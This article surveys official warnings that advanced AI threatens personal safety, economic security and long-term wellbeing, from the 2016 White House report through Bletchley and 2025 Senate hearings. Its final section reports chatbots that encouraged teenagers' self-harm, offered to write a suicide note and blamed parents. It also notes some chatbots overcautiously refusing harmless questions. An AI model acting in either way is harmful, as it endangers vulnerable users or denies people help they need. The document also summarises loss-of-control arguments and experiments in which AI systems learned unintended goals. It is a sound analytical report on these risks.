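# Official warnings that advanced AI threatens more than jobs

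## What the claim says and how a warning is framed

Official warnings about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are public statements by ministers, legislators, regulators and international organisations that it could do serious harm. The most familiar warning is about jobs, but officials now also warn that advanced AI endangers personal safety, economic security and long-term wellbeing. "Advanced AI" here means the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, which official texts often call frontier AI. A "policymaker" is any person or body with a formal role in making public rules.

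Personal safety covers death, crime against the person, and physical or psychological injury. For a household, economic security means protection against sudden or lasting loss of income and savings; for a state, it means protection against economic dependence and disruption. Long-term wellbeing, the least precise of the three terms, covers slow damage to people's judgement, relationships and institutions, as well as the possibility that humanity loses control of AI or does not survive it. The broader claim includes unemployment, which belongs under economic security, and adds that people can lose their savings, access to credit or health because of AI while they stay in work.

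General-purpose AI systems learn patterns from very large amounts of data and can write text and software, make images and video, and operate a computer. By late 2026, the strongest systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A year earlier, they could reliably finish only those that take a person about half an hour, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped prepare (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). In mathematics, they have gone from earning gold-medal scores on Olympiad questions to proving famous open conjectures. Many AI systems now work as agents, which carry out long series of steps with little human oversight. More than a billion people use AI, and the methods for controlling and monitoring it remain imperfect.

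### The familiar warning about jobs

In October 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont released the jobs warning in a very stark form. In the Senate HELP Committee Minority Staff's *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025), the number of American jobs that AI and automation could replace within ten years comes to nearly 100 million. (HELP is the committee on health, education, labor and pensions, where Sanders is the senior member from the minority party.)

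The staff began with the federal government's catalogue of occupations, which lists 15,638 tasks across 774 of them. They asked GPT-4.1, a model from the company OpenAI, to sort each task into one of four classes: not automatable within ten years, automatable with a person still involved, partly automatable, or fully automatable. They gave an occupation's core tasks twice the weight of its supplementary ones, converted the score into a percentage of workers displaced, and multiplied by the number of people in that occupation in 2023:

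jobs replaced = sum over all occupations of (share of workers displaced × workers in 2023)

For fast food and counter workers the share was 89 per cent, or about 3.3 million jobs. The whole sum was 97 million.

That total comes from multiplying a language model's estimates about tasks by a headcount, not from observing employers replace workers. Even if a machine can do a task, an employer may not cut the job, because cost, law, customers' preferences and the growth of new work also affect the decision. The Senate HELP Committee Minority Staff concede much of this, writing that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and presenting the figure as one potential future. The evidence that Bengio and colleagues collected up to December 2025 showed no effect on overall employment, though demand had begun to fall for early-career workers in some exposed occupations, such as writing.

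Still, the warning about jobs is easy to grasp. It has one mechanism (a machine does the work), one number, and remedies that follow from both, including a 32-hour week with no loss in pay, a tax on robots, and a rule that large companies give workers at least 20 per cent of their stock. The broader claim is harder to grasp because it involves many mechanisms, and harms as different as a suicide, a stolen pension and a decline in critical thinking have no common unit.

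### Hazard, risk, threat and warning

Officials often use "hazard" and "risk" interchangeably. The glossary of Bengio and colleagues defines a hazard as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm, and a risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. The simplest way to combine them is multiplication, which makes a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths equal to the certainty of a thousand deaths. Few governments would treat the two alike, because the small chance may leave nothing to observe for decades.

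In security work, a threat is someone or something that could exploit a weakness, but in political speech the word covers nearly any danger. An early warning is a public statement that a harm may occur, made before it has occurred on the scale feared. For example, if an AI system can find flaws in a hospital's software, that ability is the source of the hazard, and a criminal gang with access to the system is a threat. The risk depends on how likely an attack is and how many patients it would hurt. A health minister who speaks publicly about the risk before such an attack is giving an early warning.

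The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, also distinguishes actual harm from potential harm. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an "AI incident" as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm, and an "AI hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The definitions list four kinds of harm: injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights (including labour rights), and damage to property, communities or the environment. They do not list unemployment itself.

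AI can also harm people by different routes, which Bengio and colleagues sort into three categories. In malicious use, or misuse, a person uses AI to cause harm on purpose. In a malfunction, the system fails to work as its developer or user intended. Systemic risk arises when wide use of AI changes how people, organisations or markets behave. (The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" in a different sense, tied to the high-impact capabilities of particular models, so "society-wide effects" is the safer phrase.) The route matters for policy even when the loss is the same. A woman may lose her savings to an AI-written scam, to an AI agent's mistaken payment, or to a long spell without work after demand for her trade collapses. The police can pursue the scammer and a court can make the agent's supplier pay, but neither can do much about her unemployment, which is a matter for tax and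 welfare policy.

The term "AI safety" also causes confusion. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) observe that researchers often reserve it for catastrophic risks from future systems and treat bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal. They argue that the field should include every effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI, so that each effort is judged on its merits. Policymakers speak in a similarly broad way when they promise to keep people safe. However, the broader definition puts a faulty medical alert and a terrorist attack under the same term, even though they differ in scale and need different regulators.

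### How wording points to a remedy

Officials who talk about AI have to choose what to mention. Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)* quotes the communication scholar Robert Entman, who defined framing as selecting certain parts of a situation and making them prominent in a text. The choice favours one definition of the problem, cause, moral judgement or remedy over others. Two speakers can frame the same facts differently without either lying.

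The sociologists Benford and Snow (2000), in *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, divide framing into three tasks. Diagnostic framing identifies a problem and who or what is to blame, prognostic framing proposes what to do about it, and motivational framing gives people a reason to act. Their review of case studies suggests that diagnosis and remedy tend to match, because naming a cause narrows the solutions that look reasonable, though they treat this as a question for further research. People who agree on a danger may still disagree about its cause. In the 1980s, American peace groups all feared nuclear war but disagreed over whether to blame the arms industry, capitalism, runaway technology or one of the superpowers. Benford and Snow also report a problem for anyone who issues warnings. When those activists stressed how severe and urgent the nuclear threat was, they came to feel less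 able to do anything about it.

This theory grew out of the study of protest movements, whose members must persuade others to act, whereas a minister can often act directly. It carries over to parliaments all the same. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, used it to sort what legislators in 33 countries said about AI and work. Their diagnostic frames present AI as a threat or as an opportunity. What Benford and Snow call prognostic framing they call response frames, and they distinguish four:

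- compensation, such as unemployment insurance, shorter working hours or a basic income;
- training;
- enablement and investment, which speeds up adoption;
- regulation and restriction, which sets the terms on which employers may use AI.

Under this scheme, the Sanders report combines compensation, in the form of a shorter week, with restriction, in the form of a robot tax. Its diagnosis also weakens the case for training. The staff argue that if AI takes the coding jobs too, nobody can tell a redundant factory worker to learn to code.

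The wording of a warning can strongly affect how people understand it. Bengio and colleagues report that an AI agent in one competition identified 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. Systems have improved since. A policymaker could present the competition result in at least three ways.

| Frame | Diagnosis | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | An attack on a hospital or a power grid could injure people | Tests before release, limits on who may use the model, faster repairs in essential services |
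| Economic | Break-ins and ransom demands drain money from households and from firms too small to keep up with repairs | Liability for software makers, insurance, public money for maintenance |
| National security | A rival state could find the flaws first and use them | Secrecy, export controls, early access for the country's own cyber defenders |

These remedies can conflict. A hospital wants to hear about a flaw at once so it can fix it, while an intelligence agency may prefer to keep the flaw secret and use it. Each frame also assumes something the competition did not test: that essential services run the vulnerable code, that the losses fall on people who cannot bear them, or that a rival has an equally good system. The same result also supports an opportunity frame, since defenders can use the same tool to look for flaws. Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether attackers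 or defenders will gain more.

Two Democratic senators set out different AI agendas in July 2026. On 10 July, Edward Markey of Massachusetts released an agenda against the "immediate harms" of AI to children, workers, patients and neighbourhoods (Senator Markey's office, 2026). Eleven days later, Mark Warner of Virginia, vice chairman of the Senate's intelligence committee, presented his. Senator Warner's office, in *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda* (2026), described its focus as the economy, national security, competition and American workers, with the aim of keeping the United States in the lead. Both agendas cover data centres, which house the computers that run AI. Markey treats them as a burden on the people who live nearby, while Warner's first priority is to build AI infrastructure responsibly.

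### One agenda, sorted into the three parts

The *AI Accountability Agenda* from Senator Markey's office labels the parts of its argument unusually clearly. Under each of its six headings are passages called "The Threat", "The Human Cost" and "The Solution", which correspond fairly well to diagnosis, motivation and response. Matching the headings to the parts of the broader claim takes some judgement, and five of the six fit more than one part.

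| Heading (shortened) | Main part | Also touches | One of its bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | Economic security, including jobs | Personal safety: work quotas that raise injury rates | Warehouse Worker Protection Act |
| Children and teens | Personal safety | Long-term wellbeing: emotional dependence on chatbots | Youth AI Privacy Act |
| Civil rights | Economic security: loans, housing, hiring | Long-term wellbeing: entrenched inequality | AI Civil Rights Act |
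| Healthcare | Personal safety | Economic security: coverage decisions and bills | Right to Override Act |
| Data centres | Economic security: electricity prices | Personal safety and long-term wellbeing: water, air, environment | AI Environmental Impacts Act |
| AI wealth | Economic security | None directly | Equal Tax Act |

The example under the healthcare heading fits more than one of the parts. An AI system in California wrongly flagged a patient for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The nurse doubted the alert, but hospital rules required her to act on it unless a physician approved an override, and she could be punished if she was wrong. She drew blood, which exposed the patient to a needless risk of infection and added to the bill.

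Such cases show that a harm can happen, but not how common it is. Some are also in dispute. A mother alleged that chatbots had groomed her 14-year-old son before he died by suicide, and a developer denies that its data centre spoiled a Georgia woman's well. Another kind of evidence covers a whole population, such as the estimate that data centres added $9.3 billion to customers' costs in one mid-Atlantic and Midwestern electricity region in 2025.

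Warnings about AI usually treat job loss as the present harm and other dangers as speculative, but the agenda from Senator Markey's office does the reverse. His office calls AI "no longer a future challenge" and describes surveillance at work, biased scoring and chatbot dependence as happening now, while it calls the loss of millions of jobs a "longer-term threat". The agenda covers much more than jobs, but none of its six headings concerns cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control, the dangers that other officials put first.

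### What makes a rule binding

A rule is binding when it creates a legal duty that a public authority or a court can enforce with a penalty or an order. Strong wording and wide support do not make a rule binding. The AI Environmental Impacts Act would be binding if enacted, because it would require data centres to report their effects and fine those that fail to, but as a bill it imposes no legal duty.

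Markey's proposals are at different stages of becoming law. In July 2026, the Protecting Communities from Data Center Impacts Act was a discussion draft, while the children's privacy bill COPPA 2.0 had passed the Senate by unanimous consent, according to Senator Markey's office. A committee has since approved the Youth AI Privacy Act without opposition, his office announced in *Senator Markey Celebrates Unanimous Committee Passage of His Youth AI Privacy Act*. A federal bill normally needs approval from both chambers of Congress and the president's signature to become law.

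A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no authority can enforce. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated documents on how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Bengio and colleagues describe such practices as largely voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to require some of them by law. If a company stops keeping its promise, a regulator cannot punish it unless some other law applies.

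### Three meanings of "theoretical"

People who doubt a warning may call the danger theoretical. They may mean that nobody has observed the harm, that the case for it rests on argument, or only that its likelihood or size is uncertain.

Bengio and colleagues find that AI-assisted fraud is well documented, so it is theoretical only in the sense that systematic data on its prevalence and severity are limited. The risk that AI will help people make biological weapons is harder to classify. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons. This evidence concerns what the models can do and does not come from an actual attack.

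The fear that AI systems will escape human control rests mostly on argument. As Harding and Kirk-Giannini summarise the reasoning, more capable systems will pursue longer-range goals without supervision, and those goals will probably conflict with human flourishing, since almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources. Proponents of this argument also cite experiments in which AI systems learned a goal other than the one their designers intended. The Sanders figure of 97 million jobs, by contrast, is theoretical in all three senses, although it belongs to the warning that many people find most concrete.

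Records of past harm can settle only some of this. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which draws on the OECD's incident monitor up to August 2026, finds that misuse and crime, damage to the reliability of information, and risks to critical systems are already more pronounced than other dangers in actual incidents, model capabilities and practical settings. But the monitor works from public sources, so it tends to miss harms that are slow or private. It also could not record a rare catastrophe as an incident until it happened, and before then could at most list hazards.

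## The first official warnings, 2016 to 2023

Between 2016 and 2023, a number of policymakers warned that advanced AI could cause an unprecedented catastrophe, although they had no past example to point to. Defining an early warning as any statement made before the harm would be too broad. It would count a minister as giving a warning even if they mentioned a danger only to dismiss it, or read out an expert's fear without saying whether the expert was right.

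The definition is more useful with two conditions. The policymaker should assert the danger, in their own words or by endorsing someone else's, and the danger should affect what they propose. If the plan would be the same without it, the danger is only a passing remark. A single speech can therefore warn of one harm and merely mention another, as several of the texts below do.

### Watching for benchmarks in 2016

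In October 2016 the White House published the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The council, which coordinates science policy across US federal agencies, distinguished narrow AI, which handles one kind of task such as translation, from general AI, a still hypothetical system at least as capable as a person across all mental tasks. It also described a scenario that some people feared, in which machines design better and better machines until people can neither understand nor control them and, at worst, humanity goes extinct. The council called this a "dystopian vision" and concluded that such long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

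The council thought general AI was at least decades away. Until then, it argued, the right policies were almost the same whether or not the fear of catastrophe was justified: deal with the security, privacy and safety problems already visible, and fund research into the longer-term ones. If that is correct, a government does not need to decide how likely a catastrophe is, but the argument holds only while general AI is decades away. A government that expected it within five years would have reason to inspect the most capable systems before release, a precaution that a photo-labelling program would not justify.

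By the council's own account, the possibility of extinction did not change its plans, so the passage is not an early warning. The same report does warn that automation could widen the wage gap between less and more educated workers, and the council wanted public policy to respond by retraining people.

John Holdren and Megan Smith, the president's science and technology advisers, wrote in the covering letter that machines were "very unlikely" to match human intelligence broadly within 20 years. The council knew how poor such forecasts tend to be. It cited a review in which technology forecasts reaching more than ten years ahead rarely did better than a coin flip, and a survey in which half of AI researchers thought general AI at least 50 per cent likely by 2040. It therefore proposed to look for milestones. The researchers whom officials consulted suggested three kinds:

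- success at broad, loosely structured tasks, such as a robot that can do all the routine housecleaning a person can;
- a single method that does the work of several separate ones;
- the solution of a particular technical problem, above all transfer learning, in which a system that has learned to translate English into Spanish picks up Chinese-to-French translation, or Russian poetry, much faster.

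By 2023 general-purpose language models had largely met the milestones of a single method and of transfer learning. The council had recommended that officials report on such milestones to the administration's leaders, that the government monitor research in other countries for "early warning" of them, and that companies tell the government when one was near. But it also noted that competition might make commercial laboratories more secretive and their progress harder to follow.

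President Barack Obama described much the same idea to the magazine *Wired* that month. *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of general AI, includes the key passage. Obama saw "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" that would show general intelligence was approaching. He thought that if it took three or five decades to arrive, later generations would see it coming and work out what to do. In the meantime, he had told his national security team to worry more about nearer dangers. Splinter's *President Obama is worried about robots taking your job, not your life* adds his advice to keep somebody "close to the power cord". It also reports his remark that most people were worrying about their jobs and not about the singularity, the point at which machines rapidly surpass human intelligence.

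Benchmarks can protect people only if the signs appear before the danger does, someone outside the companies can see them, and there is time to respond. The government also has to know what it will do when a sign appears. Neither Obama nor the council specified a response to any milestone, so nobody was required to act when one was passed.

Even this much attention to distant dangers drew objections. The White House had asked the public for comments and received 161, some of which MIRI excerpted. Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce wrote that fears of rogue AI rest on the mistaken idea that machines can acquire a will of their own. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, asked officials not to discuss AI in alarming terms when nobody could quantify the risk. Stephen Smith, writing for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, reported that most researchers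 were sceptical about superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and did not want false fears to curtail their work. But he also called research on safer AI urgent, and suggested that governments consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions where people could not keep up. Ian Goodfellow, then at OpenAI, wanted the government to fund work on aligning AI with its users' values before serious trouble occurred.

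### Non-aligned AI in a British strategy

Five years later, the UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) also mentioned science fiction, but to make the opposite point. It conceded that general AI might sound like fiction, but said concern about safety was "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field". It said the government took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned" general AI, meaning a system whose goals differ from those people intend, and the unforeseeable changes it would bring to Britain and the world.

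Ministers hedged their warning and gave no likelihood. They focused first on the effects of existing systems. They noted that the promised breakthroughs had always remained about 20 years away since the 1950s, and they expected AI to disrupt society long before any system "wakes up". They identified non-aligned systems as a source of harm but did not say what such a system would do to anyone. The word "catastrophic" appears among the strategy's planned actions, but no catastrophe is specified.

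The Office for AI, a government unit, would coordinate the assessment of long-term risks, and the government would monitor progress in the field more precisely. Officials would also work with defence, national security and research bodies on how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks. Ministers put this last task in their slowest group, for the next twelve months and beyond. These modest actions were part of a ten-year plan to make Britain an AI "superpower" with "the most pro-innovation regulatory environment in the world". Still, a government that thought the fear baseless would have no reason to set up these processes. Unlike the American passage of 2016, the British one meets both conditions, though only just.

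### A fear about humanity becomes a fear about jobs

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, brought the subject to a much wider audience. On 16 May 2023 a US Senate subcommittee questioned OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. The official transcript is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024).

Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, who chaired the hearing, opened it with a recording of his voice cloned by software from his speeches, reading words written by ChatGPT. He then listed harms that people had already seen, including voice-cloning fraud, the harassment of women and housing discrimination, all of which could still grow in scale. His warning about future harm concerned work. He said that "perhaps the biggest nightmare" was a new industrial revolution that would displace millions of workers.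 Josh Hawley of Missouri, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, raised an alarm without asserting a danger when he asked whether AI would resemble the printing press or the atom bomb and said that nobody in the room knew.

Later Blumenthal quoted Altman, who had written years before that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have had in mind "the effect on jobs, which is really my biggest nightmare". Altman responded by talking about jobs. He said that GPT-4, OpenAI's latest model, was "a tool, not a creature", and that it would automate some jobs entirely but better ones would follow. Marcus then pointed out that employment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never told the senators what was. When given the chance to reply, Altman talked about jobs again before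 saying that the industry could do significant harm to the world.

Altman's sentence is about the survival of the species, but even a well-prepared senator took it to be about the more familiar subject of employment. Blumenthal accordingly spoke of skill training and relocation for workers. For faulty or abusive products, he wanted independent testing, disclosure of known risks, scorecards similar to nutrition labels, liability for companies, and bans on a few extreme uses. None of these addresses a machine that people cannot control, though independent tests might help to detect one. The closest proposal came from a company, when Altman suggested that the government license and test models above a certain level of capability. Montgomery preferred rules for particular uses and opposed regulating the technology itself.

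### One sentence from outside government

Two weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety released the Statement on AI Risk, which was harder to misread in that way. It begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Altman, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. Goodfellow also signed, but Meta's leaders did not.

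The statement gives no mechanism, date or probability, and it does not propose a law. The researcher David Krueger had suggested a single sentence because more people could agree on one than on a long letter. According to a short preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), concerns about the most severe risks can be difficult to voice, and the sentence was meant to open up discussion. The comparison with nuclear war is about how much priority the risk deserves, so a reader could accept it while thinking extinction very unlikely, provided they thought extinction bad enough.

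The statement came from a charity, so it was not an official warning, although a few policymakers signed it, including the US congressman Ted Lieu and Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister. It matters here because it gave officials a sentence to quote. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, shared it online and wrote that the government was looking at it very carefully. When asked about it, the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, said the country had to mitigate AI's risks to seize its opportunities, but she did not mention extinction.

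### The Security Council and the European Parliament

On 18 July 2023 the UN Security Council held its first debate on AI, at Britain's invitation. Secretary-General António Guterres had told the General Assembly six years earlier that AI would dramatically affect development, work and the social fabric. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres (2023) now said he was "shocked and impressed" by generative AI, which produces text, images and sound.

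Guterres put misuse first. *UN Security Council debates risks, benefits of AI* (Aitken, 2023) reported his warning that AI in the hands of terrorists, criminals or states could cause "horrific levels of deaths and destruction" and deep psychological damage. On larger dangers, he cited AI's creators, who he said had themselves warned that "potentially catastrophic and existential risks lie ahead", according to the Daily Tribune (2023), a Philippine newspaper. He endorsed their warning in the next sentence, saying that a failure to act would be a dereliction of duty to present and future generations.

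Guterres hedged least of all the officials in this period. His speech used "could" and "potentially" but offered no reassurance, and it cited a specific present harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks that were already targeting UN peacekeeping and humanitarian operations (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Malicious use of AI could cause ‘unimaginable’ damage, says UN boss*, 2023). He wanted a new UN body to deal with the threats. He also urged the Council to work towards common measures for transparency, accountability and oversight (United Nations, *UN / Artificial Intelligence Peace and Security*, 2023).

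Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, went further in adopting the Statement on AI Risk. In her State of the Union address to the European Parliament on 13 September, she told members not to underestimate the threat, then read out the statement's sentence in full. She did not say how likely extinction was, but she warned that the window to guide AI was narrowing because it was advancing faster than even its developers had expected. She asked for quick adoption of the AI Act and for an international panel of experts on AI's risks and benefits, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years before the statement appeared, so the statement cannot have prompted the proposal. Her request for a panel is better evidence that the warning changed her plans.

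### Sunak on extinction and lost sleep

*Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), given on 26 October, a week before Sunak hosted an international summit on AI safety, was the fullest warning yet from a head of government. The government had just published its analysis of the risks, with an assessment by the intelligence agencies. Sunak went through the harms roughly from most to least likely. He said AI could make chemical or biological weapons easier to build, help terrorists spread destruction, and help criminals with cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In "the most unlikely but extreme cases", humanity could lose control of AI completely. Sunak then read out the sentence on extinction.

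Sunak immediately added that this was not a risk people needed to be "losing sleep over right now". He said that he did not want to be alarmist and that some experts thought it would never happen. But he argued that leaders had to act because the consequences would be so serious and so many developers were themselves worried.

Sunak could warn about AI and still tell people not to worry because he was calm about the probability of disaster but grave about its severity. The warning and the reassurance also concern different people. A parent achieves nothing by lying awake over superintelligence, but a government can hire staff to test models. Similarly, air safety investigators study improbable failures so that passengers do not have to.

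The government also acted on the danger. Sunak announced an AI Safety Institute to examine new models for everything from bias to the most extreme risks, on top of £100 million for an existing taskforce. Only the companies were then testing their own products. The institute built on the benchmark idea of 2016, but government staff would now look inside the models instead of waiting for companies to report. Sunak also proposed a global expert panel to write a report on the state of the science. The speech was therefore a stronger early warning than the British strategy of 2021.

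Sunak's reassurance is still open to criticism. "Right now" implies that a time for worry could come, but he did not say how the public would recognise it. "Unlikely" is also hard to square with his statement that even developers do not always fully understand what their models could become capable of. Without that understanding, they are poorly placed to know that disaster is improbable.

A calm tone also creates a political difficulty, because a public that is not worried does not press for laws. Sunak's answer was "not to rush to regulate", arguing that nobody can write sensible laws for something they do not yet fully understand. However, the peace activists Benford and Snow described felt less able to act the more they stressed the nuclear danger, so a calm tone may keep an audience listening. The sums in the speech give some idea of the government's priorities. The safety taskforce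 had £100 million, as did a new fund for AI research into incurable diseases, and the government was spending almost £1 billion on a supercomputer.

### What Bletchley says about control

The summit at Bletchley Park produced the first international statement on these risks, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK Government published. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, affirmed it. Sunak had invited China over objections.

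The signatories began with familiar concerns such as human rights, bias and privacy, all of which they called critically important. They then turned to "frontier" AI and some narrow systems that could do comparable harm. They agreed that substantial risks might arise from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", partly because nobody fully understands what these models can do, which makes the risks hard to predict. They were most concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. The signatories also warned of the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intended or not.

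The declaration acknowledges that AI could do catastrophic harm by accident, without a terrorist or a criminal, which is a considerable admission for a text that both the United States and China accepted. But the phrase "issues of control" is vague. It covers a chatbot that ignores an instruction as well as a system that nobody can switch off. A week earlier Sunak had spoken of humanity losing control "completely", and the declaration says nothing so definite. It does not use the words "extinction", "existential" or "superintelligence". It mentions employment, the subject of the most familiar warning about AI, only in a list of areas where AI is already in use and may pose risks.

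Negotiated texts tend to include only what the most reluctant signatory will accept, and vague wording let governments with different beliefs sign the same text. The result is the minimum that 28 governments would agree to, and it is a poor guide to what any one of them believed.

The signatories called it especially urgent to deepen their understanding of the risks and of possible actions. Sunak, quoted by the Chartered Institute of Export & International Trade, likewise praised agreement on "the urgency behind understanding the risks". The signatories resolved to support a network of scientific research, build policies suited to their own circumstances and meet again. They gave developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety but created no duty that a court could enforce.

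### Who says "extinction", and how likely it is

| Speaker and date | Gravest harm, and whose claim it is | Likelihood and hedge | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Science and Technology Council, October 2016 | Extinction, as other people's fear | General AI "very unlikely" within 20 years | Track milestones, fund research |
| Obama, October 2016 | Machines that turn on people, as science fiction | General AI a long way off, "if ever" | Watch for benchmarks |
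| UK Government, September 2021 | Unspecified catastrophe, its own claim | No likelihood; existing systems come first | Assess long-term risks |
| Blumenthal, May 2023 | Loss of millions of jobs, his own claim; a threat to humanity's existence, quoting Altman | No likelihood | Testing, disclosure, liability, some bans |
| Guterres, July 2023 | Mass death through misuse, his own claim; existential risk, citing AI's creators | "Could", "potentially" | A UN body, common oversight |
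| Von der Leyen, September 2023 | Extinction, quoting the Statement on AI Risk | No likelihood | AI Act, expert panel |
| Sunak, October 2023 | Loss of control, his own claim; extinction, quoting the same statement | "Most unlikely"; perhaps never | Safety institute, expert panel, no rush to regulate |
| Bletchley signatories, November 2023 | "Catastrophic" harm, their own claim | "May", "potential" | Joint research, national policies, more summits |

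None of these officials quantified the harm. The only forecasts with dates are American ones from 2016, and they concern when general AI might arrive, not what it would do. In 2023, officials described vividly how severe the harm could be but said almost nothing about how likely it was. That was honest, since experts disagreed widely, but it gave legislators no way to judge how much a precaution was worth.

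Officials were also much more willing to speak for themselves about misuse than about extinction, for which they relied on experts and company heads. A politician with no training in computer science has good reason to rely on others, but the resulting warning is only as credible as those people, several of whom ran the companies building the technology.

### Objections at the time

Critics attacked the Statement on AI Risk within days, fearing that talk of doom would draw attention away from people whom AI was already hurting. In 2016, officials had heard a different concern from Hagemann and Smith, who feared that such talk would hold back useful research. Human Rights Watch and others argued that scientists should concentrate on known risks instead of speculative ones. Timnit Gebru, a researcher on AI ethics, objected to the prominence given to the idea that AI might act on its own, especially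 by people who had put billions into the companies concerned.

Others questioned the signatories' motives. Companies gain if the public believes their products are nearly all-powerful, and some commentators suspected an attempt at regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Sceptics also recalled confident predictions about self-driving cars that had not come true.

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, replied that societies can manage several risks at once, and named bias, misinformation and cyberattacks as urgent too. The center had also said in its press release that it was crucial to address the harms people were already feeling.

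## Threats to personal safety

Officials use the word "threat" for very different dangers to personal safety. At a US Senate hearing in September 2025, Richard Durbin of Illinois used "this threat" to mean technology that harms individual children who use it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) summarises a 2023 White House executive order as calling for tests of whether AI could make it easier to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear "threats". Such weapons could kill thousands of people who had never used an AI system.

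Harm to individual users produces many separate cases, documented in chat logs and medical notes, so researchers can in principle count them and compare users with non-users. Harm to many people at once may happen once or never, so researchers can only test the steps that would lead to it. It is also harder to avoid, since a parent can delete an app but a patient cannot opt out of a hospital's software.

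### Marginal risk

People killed themselves, broke into computers and tried to make biological weapons long before chatbots existed. To judge what AI contributes, one has to subtract:

marginal risk = chance of harm with AI − chance of harm without AI

AI can reduce overall risk if it prevents more harm than it causes. The estimated change in risk also depends on what "without AI" means. Suppose an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of success using the internet alone, 3 per cent with existing AI models, and 3.2 per cent with a new one. The new model adds 2.2 percentage points compared with the internet alone, but 0.2 compared with existing models.

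Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether the company's model Beam gave a novice more help in planning a biological weapon than Kimi K3, an existing rival. That comparison is sensible for deciding whether to release Beam, since people could still use Kimi K3 if Beam were withheld. But if every developer compares its model only with the last one released, each increase in danger can look small while the total keeps rising. A government that wants to know how much danger AI has added needs a comparison with no AI at all.

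### Chatbots and the people who use them

*Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025) contains the full testimony of three parents at the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing in September 2025. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide after months of conversation with companions on Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters. Matthew Raine's 16-year-old son first used ChatGPT for homework. Raine testified that over six months it mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as his son did, and offered to write his suicide note. A mother testifying as Jane Doe said a chatbot had encouraged her autistic teenage son to injure himself and had blamed his parents. She had set screen-time limits and parental controls, and he had no social media. He was living in a treatment centre when she testified.

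The parents were under oath but were also suing the companies, which had declined to attend. Their best evidence is the chat logs, because these preserve what the software wrote, but the logs cannot show what the child would have done without the software.

Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, promised testimony about "what is happening to millions of other Americans". *Chairman Hawley Exposes AI Chatbots for Harming Children* (2025), published by his office, included the line "Every Parent's Worst Nightmare". Millions of young people use these products. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a charity that studies children's use of technology, cited polling in which three in four teenagers had used AI companians, while only 37 per cent of parents knew that their children used AI. But these figures measure use rather than harm, and Hawley's wording conflates the two. Raine's *Written Testimony*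 (2025) similarly described a "growing epidemic", which is a claim about how often harm occurs.

Richard Blumenthal, who told the same committee in 2023 that job losses were his biggest nightmare about AI, was more precise. He compared a chatbot to a car that "didn't have proper brakes". Researchers can test this claim about design without knowing how many children have died.

Many researchers have tested how chatbots respond to suicide risk, usually by sending them messages from an invented user. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) reviews the results. Chatbots have become better at responding to direct statements about suicide, and most now offer crisis resources. They do worse when the danger is implied or emerges over several messages, which is how teenagers tend to talk about it. In one study, they responded inappropriately to indirect prompts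 at least 20 per cent of the time. In another, unsafe content increased as the conversation went on. Companion products did worse than general-purpose chatbots, probably because their makers design them for emotional connection, and a companion that sets limits may lose its user. Some chatbots are also overcautious and refuse to answer harmless questions about suicide.

Chatbots' safeguards are often poor, but nobody has established whether this has raised the number of deaths. Zuromski and colleagues found no prospective research (studies that follow young people over time) on how chatbots affect suicide risk or whether users seek help. Without such research, it is hard to rule out two explanations other than harm by the chatbot.

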